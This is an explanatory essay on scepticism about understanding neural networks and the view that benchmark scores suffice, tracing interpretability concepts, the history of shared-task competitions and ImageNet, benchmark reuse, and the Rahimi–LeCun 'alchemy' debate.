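# Scepticism about understanding neural networks, and the view that benchmarks are enough

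## What the sceptics claim, and what it means to understand a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, called neurons, and its behaviour depends on numbers set by an automatic training process. These networks recognise faces, translate between languages and produce the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone with a copy of a network can print out every number in it, but people have long disputed whether those numbers can be turned into an explanation and whether it is worth trying. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations its parts carry out. Potts (2025), a member of the field, writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that its work meets with anything from scepticism to dismissal.

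Sceptics make two separate claims. The inscrutability claim is that people cannot understand what a trained network has learned, either because this is impossible in principle or because it would take too much work. The sufficiency claim is that measured performance is enough to improve a network and to decide whether to trust it. Someone who accepts both will treat a network as a black box, judging it only by its inputs and outputs, and will see no loss in doing so. Neither claim implies the other, and some people hold only one.

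The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the writer Laura Hiscott come close to holding the inscrutability claim without the claim that benchmarks are enough. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that a step-by-step account of a large model's reasoning is probably out of reach, and that the field should plan on never getting one. But they still want researchers to look inside models, by studying and adjusting patterns of activity spread across many neurons, rather than fall back on test scores. Someone could also consistently believe that nobody can understand networks and that tests are a poor guide to them. That person should conclude that nobody ought to put a network in charge of anything dangerous.

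The sufficiency claim can also be held on its own. Potts describes colleagues who think analysis is overrated. They regard AI as engineering, and they think concrete results guide engineers better than anything as nebulous as understanding. They can hold this view and still accept that someone will explain these networks one day. The moderate version holds only that, while the field is young, messy trial and error takes fewer resources than theory.

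### How people make a network and score it

Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Training sets the weights. The numbers the neurons compute are called activations, and they change from one input to the next.

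Training usually starts from random weights. A program runs the network on some examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. A network might simply memorise its training examples, so developers keep other examples out of training and use this held-out test set only to measure performance. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems. Benchmarks are one kind of behavioural testing, which covers any evaluation based only on what a model does, including deliberate attempts to make it fail.

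Developers typically split one pool of data at random into a training part and a test part, as Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. The test score therefore estimates how the network will do on more data of the same kind. It is a much weaker guide when the inputs in use differ from the inputs in the test, a difference researchers call distribution shift.

A developer who has done all this knows exactly how the network came about, but may have no idea how it works. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights. They understood the code and taught it to students, but neither they nor anyone they knew felt able to say how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. When Geoffrey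 Hinton, one of the founders of the field, faced the objection that people designed these systems, he replied that they designed only the learning algorithm, which is "a bit like designing the principle of evolution" (CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton*, 2023). In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compares the developer to a gardener, who can plant a tomato seed, water it and weed around it without knowing how a tomato plant works.

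*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) observes that developers need only design the training process to produce a neural network, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Lillicrap and Kording add, in the sceptics' favour, that the architecture and the learning rule are far more useful than the weights of the last system to someone who wants to build the next one.

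### Two networks with one score

A small example shows what the weights can add to a score. The exclusive-or function takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two networks, each with two hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output), compute it:

Network A: ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Network B: ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

| Input (x1, x2) | A's hidden activations | A's output | B's hidden activations | B's output |
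|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Both networks score 100% on a benchmark made of the four cases that define exclusive-or, but they give different outputs at (0.5, 0.5). We can work this out without running them. Both of A's neurons add the two inputs with equal weight, so A's output depends only on the sum. It rises from 0 to 1 as the sum goes from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as the sum reaches 2. B's output is the size of the difference between the inputs. At (0.5, 0.5) the sum is 1 and the difference is 0, so A outputs 1 and B outputs 0.

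For inputs between 0 and 1, A minus B is twice the smaller input when the inputs sum to at most 1, and twice the distance from the larger input to 1 when they sum to more. The difference is therefore zero everywhere on the edge of the square of possible inputs and positive everywhere inside it. A tester who held one input at 0 or 1 and tried a million values in between for the other would find no difference.

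Sharkey and colleagues divide this kind of reverse engineering into three steps: break the system into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. In A, the first hidden neuron counts the ones, and the second is active in only one of the four cases, when both inputs are 1. The output is the count, minus two if both inputs are 1. "Both inputs are 1" is a feature, meaning a property of the input that a network represents in its activations. The neurons and their connections form a circuit, a group of connected parts that carries out an identifiable computation. B has a different circuit, in which one neuron measures how far the first input exceeds the second, and the other measures the reverse.

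To test such a guess, a researcher can use ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes. Without its second neuron, A goes wrong only on (1, 1), where it gives 2, while B without its second neuron goes wrong only on (0, 1). Ablation therefore distinguishes the networks on the same four inputs where their outputs agree. A researcher can also train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a network's activations. A probe on A's hidden neurons could learn to detect whether both inputs are 1, but a probe on B's could not separate that case from (0, 0), because B's hidden neurons are at zero in both cases. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but it takes an intervention such as ablation to show that the network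 uses it.

The sceptic can reply that we should add (0.5, 0.5) to the test. For these two networks, this would work. Any other point inside the square would also work, so a tester who drew inputs at random from the whole square would tell A from B at once, without reading any weights. If the inputs in use are always 0 or 1, the extra test is unnecessary, because the two networks give the same outputs on those inputs.

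So the reply works when somebody can think of the missing case, or find it by sampling, and can say what the right answer is. Exclusive-or, for instance, has no answer for 0.5. Sampling also quickly gets harder as inputs get larger. There are 2^400 possible black-and-white images of 20 by 20 pixels, which is more than 10^120. If two networks disagree on one in a billion of them, a tester drawing at random will need about a billion draws on average to find a disagreement. Inspecting a network can reveal the missing case, which the tester then adds to the benchmark. The improved benchmark then comes partly from looking inside, so it is not evidence that looking inside was unnecessary. Still, people find many failures without inspection. Potts, an advocate of interpretability, says that if a livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, the near-term assessment would rest on large teams of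 people and AIs trying to break the model.

Sometimes a test set lacks the case that would expose a model's flaw because no such case exists. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was correct in the hospital data, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment, and tests on held-out patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. The flaw would show in asthmatic patients whom doctors had treated as low-risk on the model's advice, but no hospital could collect such cases without endangering people. A doctor who saw the rule written down would object to it immediately.

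A more radical difficulty arises when no further case could tell two networks apart. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared pairs of small networks that draw a picture by taking in each pixel's position and giving out its colour. The finished picture therefore shows everything the network does on the task. For a picture of a skull, one network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary experiment, and the researchers trained the other conventionally to draw the same image. Although the outputs matched, the evolved network had come close to one clean component for each regularity in the picture, while the conventionally trained one had scattered and tangled the same information. When the researchers varied individual weights, they had far more scope in the evolved network to change one underlying aspect of the picture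 while keeping the rest coherent.

A defender of testing can fairly say that two networks with the same output for every input deserve the same trust. But the sufficiency claim is also about improving networks, and their internals may matter for that, because further training changes the weights. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that this applies to large models too, but their evidence comes from networks that each draw one picture, so how far it applies is an open question.

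### Why larger networks are harder to read

In networks A and B, every neuron has one function. In large networks, researchers have often found neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things, so interpreting a network neuron by neuron can mislead. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. If that is right, the natural units of explanation are patterns of activity across many neurons. The best-known tool for finding these patterns is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers have used it to extract millions of features from large language models, many of them easier to interpret than single neurons.

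Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, because neurons with several meanings can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. They also warn that many features from sparse autoencoders may have no causal effect on what the model does. A plausible name for a feature is a guess that needs the same kind of testing as the guess about A's second neuron.

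### What would count as understanding

People disagree about whether neural networks are inscrutable partly because they use different standards. Lipton complained in 2016 that papers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanations, which are added after the model has made its decision. These explanations may tell a user something useful without showing how the model arrived at the decision.

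Transparency comes at several levels. A model has simulatability if a person could work through every calculation in reasonable time, given the input and the weights. A and B easily meet this standard, but no large network does. If understanding a model required simulatability, the claim that large networks are inscrutable would be true but hardly worth arguing over. It would also be true of many other models, including some that people call interpretable. Lipton notes that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

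A model has decomposability if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a branch of a decision tree is described as "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The serious disagreement is about decomposability. Mechanistic interpretability is in effect a search for it in networks whose neurons do not readily provide it, and researchers can make progress one part at a time. But intuitive explanations can be misleading even in simple models. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether it also accounts for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

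Algorithmic transparency, Lipton's third level, concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a unique solution. For deep networks, Lipton found no comparable guarantee that training would work on a new problem. So when Lillicrap and Kording say they understand the code, they mean that they know its steps and how to use it, which is much less than knowing why it succeeds.

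Post-hoc explanations are easier to get, but they can also mislead us more easily. Saliency maps, one common kind, highlight the parts of an image to which the output is most sensitive, but moving a single pixel can produce a very different map. Another kind is a verbal justification from a second model, which is trained to match what human players said about their own play and may reveal little about how the first model selects its actions. Lipton observes that people also lack all three kinds of transparency and rely on explanations after the fact, some of which hide the real reasons. Universities, for example, have attributed admissions decisions to "leadership" when they were really based on race. A sceptic who shows that a saliency map is worthless has therefore not shown that the network is unintelligible. Enthusiasts, for their part, cannot count a chatbot's fluent account of its own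 reasoning as a success in understanding it.

Sharkey and colleagues set a more practical standard. They define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it better. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and outsiders can check it. Working out A's value at (0.5, 0.5) from its weights is a small example.

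### How strong the inscrutability claim is

People who call networks inscrutable may mean that understanding them is impossible in principle, that it takes too much effort, or that nobody has managed it yet. Lillicrap and Kording consider all three and give an unusually explicit argument for the strongest claim.

Their premise is that a meaningful understanding has to be compact, or at least that every one achieved so far has been. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. Nobody knows a similarly short set of rules for playing Go well, despite centuries of instructional books. Object recognition and language seem even harder to compress, because they depend on a mass of particular facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them. No principle generates such facts, so a network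 that performs well has to store them. Attempts to shrink networks for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, had generally stalled at about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even those networks were not readable by a person. Hendrycks and Hiscott make the same argument from the size of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes. They doubt that anyone could distil its behaviour into a paragraph, and add that if someone could, there would have been little need for so large a model.

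The argument is a good objection to seeking a short summary of everything a network does, but it is weaker against understanding in the sense of Sharkey and colleagues. No programmer holds an operating system's entire source code in mind, yet programmers repair operating systems every day by understanding the part they are working on. A person can likewise know how a dictionary is organised without memorising the entries. Hendrycks and Hiscott answer that any simplification drops the rare cases, where the danger often lies. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to certify a whole model by inspection, but not for the narrower project of explaining one behaviour. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that people might look for a proof of impossibility, but do not claim to have one. They also concede that a network must be far easier to understand than a brain, since researchers have all the information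 and can run any experiment they like. Potts makes much the same comparison, and notes that biologists seem undaunted by their harder subject.

The claim that understanding a network takes too much effort has better evidence. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers analysed part of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. After months of intensive work, they found a group of components that seemed to be responsible for a single task, but the components performed worse when the researchers slightly altered the task's format. Barez and colleagues, who favour such work, say that it requires computing power and researchers' time, that iteration is slow, and that the methods can scale poorly to large models and complex behaviours. But the effort required depends on the tools available, and researchers have since automated parts of the search for features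 and circuits. How much effort is acceptable also depends on the stakes. Months of work on one mechanism may be absurd for a film recommender but reasonable for a system that controls a power station. Hendrycks and Hiscott rest much of their case on the field's disappointing record, which is a reason to spend the money elsewhere but cannot show that understanding a network is impossible.

Most sceptics and most interpretability researchers agree that nobody yet fully understands a large network. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has claimed otherwise. It told the US President in 2023, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Researchers who work on the problem at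 the leading AI companies publicly contradicted the firm. In 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed incomplete explanations, poor scaling and unreliable control among the field's difficulties, which they described as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers".

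## The historical record: how benchmark competition came to drive progress

Nobody fully understands a large neural network, but networks have improved enormously since the 1980s, and researchers made much of that progress by competing for scores on shared tests. This record is the main historical support for the claim that benchmarks are enough. It begins with funders who had lost faith in researchers' own accounts of their progress.

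### How a shared task works

Suppose a funder wants better speech recognition. The funder can run a competition in five steps:

1. Publish training data, in this case recordings with correct transcripts.
2. Fix a metric, such as the share of words a system transcribes correctly.
3. Hold back a second set of recordings, which no competitor has heard.
4. Let each team build a system by any method it likes, and have a referee run every system on the hidden recordings.
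5. Rank the systems by score, and make the teams share their methods, so that everyone can start the next round from the winner's.

The hidden recordings are the held-out test set, and the fixed metric stops a team from choosing afterwards whichever measure makes its system look best. No step requires a team to explain how its system works. A short computer program can score the systems, and two teams with incompatible theories of language can still agree on which of them won.

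### From speech recognition to ImageNet

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the rise of this method through 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 AI papers. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US defence research agency DARPA gave a few elite AI groups large grants with few conditions. Its programme managers sometimes lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history DARPA commissioned, they relied on the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at grantees' presentations.

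Speech recognition had an especially bad name. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea, and funding was weak for years afterwards. In 1985 the DARPA programme manager Allen Sears, who had only a small budget, proposed awarding the money by competition. A colleague, Charles Wayne, organised the first contest in 1987. (Mark Liberman, a former head of linguistics at Bell Labs, gives Wayne the credit for the idea as well.)

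The two entrants were a program built on hand-written rules, from Carnegie Mellon University, and a hidden Markov model, from the company BBN. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a sequence of unobserved states and estimates from recordings how likely each state is to produce a given sound. The statistical model won narrowly, then won decisively the following year, when five more teams joined. John Makhoul, who worked on BBN's entry, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering". A crude count of correct words settled a years-long debate about whether to write rules or learn from data. The debate was not about whether to understand the resulting system. Engineers chose what the states in these models stood for, so the winning system was much easier to interpret than a modern neural network.

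One of Liberman's colleagues complained that formal evaluation was like being back in first grade, but money was scarce and people took part. DARPA and the US standards institute NIST went on to run similar contests in machine translation, fingerprint identification and other fields. Liberman later concluded that error rates fell by a roughly fixed percentage each year towards a floor set by the task and the quality of the data, and that most of the progress came from many small improvements.

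University researchers were adopting a looser version of the method. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download. Researchers compared results on a held-out part of each dataset. No referee kept that part hidden, so competitors were trusted not to train on it.

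The statistician Leo Breiman gave the new attitude its best-known defence. When he returned to academia after thirteen years of consulting, he found that nearly every article in the leading journals began by assuming a model of how the data arose. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, described nature as a black box that takes in some variables and produces others. One culture of statisticians assumes a mechanism inside the box, such as a weighted sum plus random noise, then estimates the weights and draws conclusions from them. The other treats the mechanism as unknown, looks for any function that predicts the outputs, and judges it by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second.

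Breiman's main complaint was that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, and are wrong about nature if the model is a poor imitation. The usual checks were too weak to catch a poor imitation, which a test of predictions would at least expose. When he simulated data in seven dimensions with a controlled amount of nonlinearity, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the nonlinearity was extreme. Two statisticians could also fit different models to the same data, pass every check and reach different conclusions about how nature worked.

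Breiman's critics thought he had made prediction too important. In the discussion printed with the article, the British statistician David Cox replied that predictive success was not the primary basis for choosing a model. Judea Pearl, known for his work on the mathematics of cause and effect, recalls in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020) that he was also unhappy with the emphasis. A model can predict well and still be no guide to the effects of an intervention, as with the pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk for asthmatic patients.

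Breiman's support for today's sceptics is less clear than it may seem. He was willing to leave the workings of nature unexplained, but he still wanted to learn from the model. In a section of the article called "Information from a Black Box", he argued that an accurate algorithm can yield more reliable information about how inputs relate to outputs than a conventional statistical model can. His own showpiece also depended on understanding. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to identify compounds containing chlorine from their mass spectra, which are inexpensive to measure. Breiman's team had data on 30,000 compounds and held back 5,000 for testing. Two standard statistical methods proved hard to adapt to spectra of varying length. The team then studied the marks that chlorine leaves in a spectrum, turned that knowledge into 1,500 yes-or-no questions, and used them to build a decision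 tree that was 95% accurate.

Computer vision had a similar dispute a decade later. Traditionally, researchers designed by hand the part of a system that picked out edges, textures and other useful properties of an image, and only the final classifier learned from data. In deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, both parts are learned. LeCun (2013) contrasted the two approaches in *Scene Understanding With Deep Learning*. In 2012 the leading vision conference, CVPR, rejected a paper from Yann LeCun's group at New York University about labelling the objects and surfaces in a scene. LeCun protested in a letter to the organisers that soon became public. He wrote that the system had beaten all published results on three standard datasets and ran much faster than its rivals, but that the reviewers had treated its lack of hand-designed features as a fault. He said he would stop submitting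 to vision conferences.

People who want a paper to teach them something about vision have some reason to be dissatisfied with a system that learns everything for itself, but LeCun's standard soon prevailed. Later in 2012 a network called AlexNet entered the annual competition on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million labelled images, and its error rate was more than 10 percentage points lower than any other entry's. Koch and Peterson describe its design as nearly identical to that of a network LeCun had built in 1989, so it was not a theoretical breakthrough. But AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 10,000 in the earlier network, and its makers could train it because they used graphics cards made for video games. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats AlexNet as the accepted starting point of the shift to deep learning. In 2013 LeCun and others founded their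 own conference, ICLR.

The culture Breiman described as a minority has since grown outside computer science too. *From inference to prediction* (2026) found that since 2015 deep learning and AI have grown faster than overall scientific output in all four broad domains of research. Linear and logistic regression, the standard tools of Breiman's first culture, have stagnated or fallen behind, although logistic regression remains strong in medicine.

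### Scale, and a narrower field

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their systems. He wrote that this helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying. But progress then levels off, and a breakthrough comes from general methods, chiefly search and learning, that improve as computers get cheaper. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs that relied on human knowledge of the game.

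Sutton's essay is about what people should build into a system, not whether they should examine what it has learned, though sceptics sometimes use it as an argument against studying networks. Someone can accept the whole lesson, train a network with no built-in knowledge of chess, and then examine what it has learned about the game. Sutton comes closest to claiming that networks are inscrutable when he calls the contents of minds irredeemably complex, but he offers that as a reason to stop designing those contents by hand. His four histories of successful engineering don't show how hard those contents are to understand.

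Sutton's examples also have a selection problem. He picked fields where general methods had already won, and where a clear score, or a winner and a loser, made the victory easy to see. In fields without a good metric, neither side could have won so visibly.

Koch and Peterson agree that benchmarks and scale produced the field's fastest progress, but they also describe the drawbacks. They estimated how many papers 14 leading conferences published on each of five approaches between 1993 and 2018. Before 2013, several approaches coexisted, each with its own strengths. Decision trees and Bayesian networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another) were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s partly because people could read them. Support vector machines followed, with attractive mathematical guarantees. After 2013, work on neural networks grew rapidly while work on the other approaches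 stayed flat, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop.

Koch and Peterson explain the narrowing partly by incentives. If a paper needs a record score to count as important, a researcher's safest course is to make a small change to the current record-holding method. Reviewers once asked for other things as well. Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, which shows accuracy against the number of training examples and so favours methods that learn from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these curves. Companies with huge datasets and computing budgets then had a strong incentive to continue with an approach that reliably improved scores. François Chollet, who created a widely used deep-learning library, told Koch and Peterson that people in the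 field build systems and compare what those systems can do, which he called engineering rather than science.

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* argues that benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other, because benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and the opacity of those networks made them harder to judge in any other way. If so, the field relied on scores partly because it did not understand its models, and this reliance is not independent evidence that understanding was unnecessary.

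Publication counts cannot show how much of the narrowing was a loss. Researchers may have dropped the other approaches because of pressure from benchmarks, or because those approaches were worse. Koch and Peterson themselves report that the other approaches could not use graphics cards and large datasets to the same extent. They also think it is impossible to answer whether a monoculture is better or worse than traditional science.

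### Why a test score can be trusted without understanding

The method has a mathematical basis that requires no knowledge of the model. Suppose the test cases are independent random draws from the population of cases that matter, and somebody fixes the model before looking at them. Each case is then like a toss of a biased coin, where the bias is the model's true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the measured accuracy can stray. With n test cases,

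probability that the error is at least ε ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

If n is 10,000 and the right-hand side is 5%, ε is 0.0136, so the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% confidence. The formula does not depend on how the model works, so it applies equally to a decision tree with three branches and a network with a trillion weights.

It also copes well with many competitors. If k people each bring a model, the chance that at least one score is misleading is at most k times the chance for a single model, so we put 2k in place of 2 and solve again:

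ε = √( ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n ).

For a million models and the same 10,000 cases, the margin is about 3.0 points. This is only slightly more than double the margin for one model, because the margin depends on k only through its logarithm. Researchers can therefore use a single modest test set to compare a very large number of models, provided that everyone chose their models in advance.

In practice, researchers look at the scores, change their models and test again on the same data, so the later models depend on the test set and the calculation no longer covers them. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the correct answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions are coin flips, so that no method can truly do better than 50%. A competitor submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. By luck, a typical set will score about 0.4 points above or below 50%. The competitor reverses all the guesses in every set that scored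 below 50%, then submits the majority vote of the 1,000 sets. The vote will score about 60% on this test, and 50% on any new one. The margin for 1,000 models chosen in advance would have been 2.3 points, but the vote's score is off by ten points because the competitor used the test scores to build it.

A milder version of this can happen without cheating. A researcher who keeps only the changes that raise the score is also using the test set as training data. By the late 2010s researchers had done this with ImageNet for most of a decade, and it was reasonable to suspect that much of the recorded progress was an illusion.

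For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, then ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, far more than sampling error of the kind calculated above could explain. Either reuse of the original test set had inflated the old scores, or the new images were harder.

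If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test, the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, improvements on the old test came with slightly larger improvements on the new one, and the models stayed in nearly the same order. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse of the old test had not caused the drop. When they selected only the images whose labels people agreed on most readily, the models scored a little higher than on the original test. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued that noise in the measure of agreement had made the new set harder than intended. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

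This result supports the sufficiency claim much better for improving networks than for deciding whether to trust them. To improve a network, researchers mainly need to know which of two versions is better, and the old benchmark had ranked versions correctly despite years of overuse. Deciding whether to trust a network requires knowing how often it will be wrong. That error rate changed by more than ten points when careful researchers tried to reproduce the same test, because of unintended differences between the images that took further research to explain.

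### Benchmarks as a subject of study

Moritz Hardt, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has made this puzzle a research programme. In an essay with the same title as his 2025 book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he accepts most of the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and transfer poorly to the real world. Statisticians had advised keeping test sets locked away, but machine-learning researchers published them online. Hardt writes that "benchmarks are the mistake that made machine learning", and he wants to know why the mistake worked.

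Hardt's answer is that model rankings, which he calls the main scientific export of benchmarks, carry over from one dataset to another even though scores do not. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and models rank in much the same order there as on ImageNet. In a stronger test, researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet in size but differing as much as possible in every other way. When they trained the main architectures of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

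ImageNot is evidence about methods for making networks, because the researchers retrained every model. It shows that a design that learns well from one collection of images will probably learn well from another. It does not show how one particular trained network, such as one used by a hospital or a car maker, will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

Hardt's group has also proved results about how to build benchmarks, which *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page on the institute's website, summarises. Some of them go against common sense. For example, when the people labelling test data are unreliable, collecting only one label per item is best for ranking models. The group also showed that progress can stall after a few rounds on dynamic benchmarks, in which people update an ageing test by repeatedly adding cases that defeat the current models.

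Language models have weakened the old regularities. They are trained on huge amounts of internet text, so a model may rank highly because its training data included material very like the test. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who has crammed. He proposes giving every model the same preparation by training each one further on data for the task before testing it.

Language benchmarks also tend to combine many tasks into one ranking, which creates a problem known from voting theory. Suppose model X beats model Y on two tasks out of three, and we rank them by adding up their places. X leads with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, against 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 for Y. Then two weak models join, which come last on the first two tasks but finish between Y and X on the third. X's total rises to 6 and Y leads with 5, although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task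 benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way, and that rankings become more sensitive to irrelevant changes as the tasks become more varied.

Finally, people are running out of ways to mark the answers of models that outperform them, and several well-known benchmarks were no longer useful by 2026. Models can mark each other's work, but they are biased towards their own answers. Statistical corrections can help, but if the model being judged is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of answers people have checked. Hardt, who thinks benchmarks have proved their value, concludes that the field used them for decades without understanding why they worked, and avoided trouble mostly by luck.

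### What the history can settle

The historical record shows that engineers can improve a neural network without first understanding it. Noam Shazeer co-invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In 2020 he ended a paper on a set of successful modifications to it by attributing their success to "divine benevolence". In 2017 LeCun replied to [a charge that deep learning had become "alchemy"](#) by writing that useful inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them.

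LeCun's *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* defends working without a theory but does not argue against having one, since it also calls understanding a good thing.

The record also cannot show that understanding would have been useless, because there is no comparable field that spent similar money and talent on explaining its models. The nearest evidence is recent and mixed. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) concede that people still find training methods largely by trial and error and that theory plays little part in daily practice. They also describe where theory has begun to help. Developers now use simple mathematical laws to decide how to divide up computing power, and theoretical work lets them tune certain training settings on a small model and reuse them on a large one. Both examples concern how training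 behaves rather than what a particular network has learned, so they are stronger evidence against dismissing all theory than for studying the inner workings of individual networks.

We can learn even less about safety from this history, because the contests were never designed to measure it. The referee in 1987 only needed to know which team made fewer mistakes to decide who deserved a grant. The decision did not depend on which words the winner got wrong, or what would have happened if someone had acted on those errors.

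## Public arguments for judging by performance, and the replies

By December 2017, companies were putting neural networks into hospitals and cars, where a mistake could injure someone. That month, researchers at NIPS (now NeurIPS), one of the field's main conferences, argued openly about whether good results were enough. Greydanus (2017), who was there to present work on explaining networks' decisions, wrote that the dispute spread to lunches and hallways. People on both sides seemed grateful for it, since a field driven by results had few forums for such debates.

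### Engineering comes before theory

Ali Rahimi of Google started the dispute in an acceptance speech for an award he and Benjamin Recht had won for a decade-old paper. He said that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he credited the alchemists with real advances in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists eventually had to dismantle their theories. Rahimi complained that researchers could not say why their own methods worked, while their systems were beginning to influence health care and elections.

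LeCun answered the next day, with an argument in four steps:

1. Invention usually comes before theory. The telescope preceded optical theory, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and the aeroplane preceded aerodynamics.
2. There is a reason for this order. Theorists are drawn to simple phenomena, and take up a complicated one only once it matters in practice.
3. A field that uses only the methods it has a theory for will throw away better ones.
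4. Researchers should therefore keep using what works while the theorists catch up.

LeCun cited neural networks themselves as evidence of the harm excessive caution does. Researchers had abandoned them for more than ten years, although they often worked well, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge on a solution. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. He wrote that attacking the field for lacking a theory was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot, the engineer who laid the foundations of thermodynamics.

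In several of the historical examples, some relevant understanding came before the technology. Radio came before information theory, as LeCun said, but after Maxwell's equations, which predicted radio waves. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer mathematically in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. Watt had no general theory of heat engines, but he knew why his engine was better and had not found the improvement by trial and error. He measured the steam that a model engine consumed, found that most of it went into reheating the cylinder after every stroke, and added a separate condenser so that the cylinder could stay hot.

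Rahimi was asking for something much closer to Watt's measurements than to Carnot's theory. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he agreed that alchemical methods speed the field up, and said that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers could learn what the best practitioners knew by intuition. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) added that they were not asking anyone to invent less. They lamented that empirical work had come to mean "beating benchmarks", when it could mean the controlled experiments physicists use to explain complex systems.

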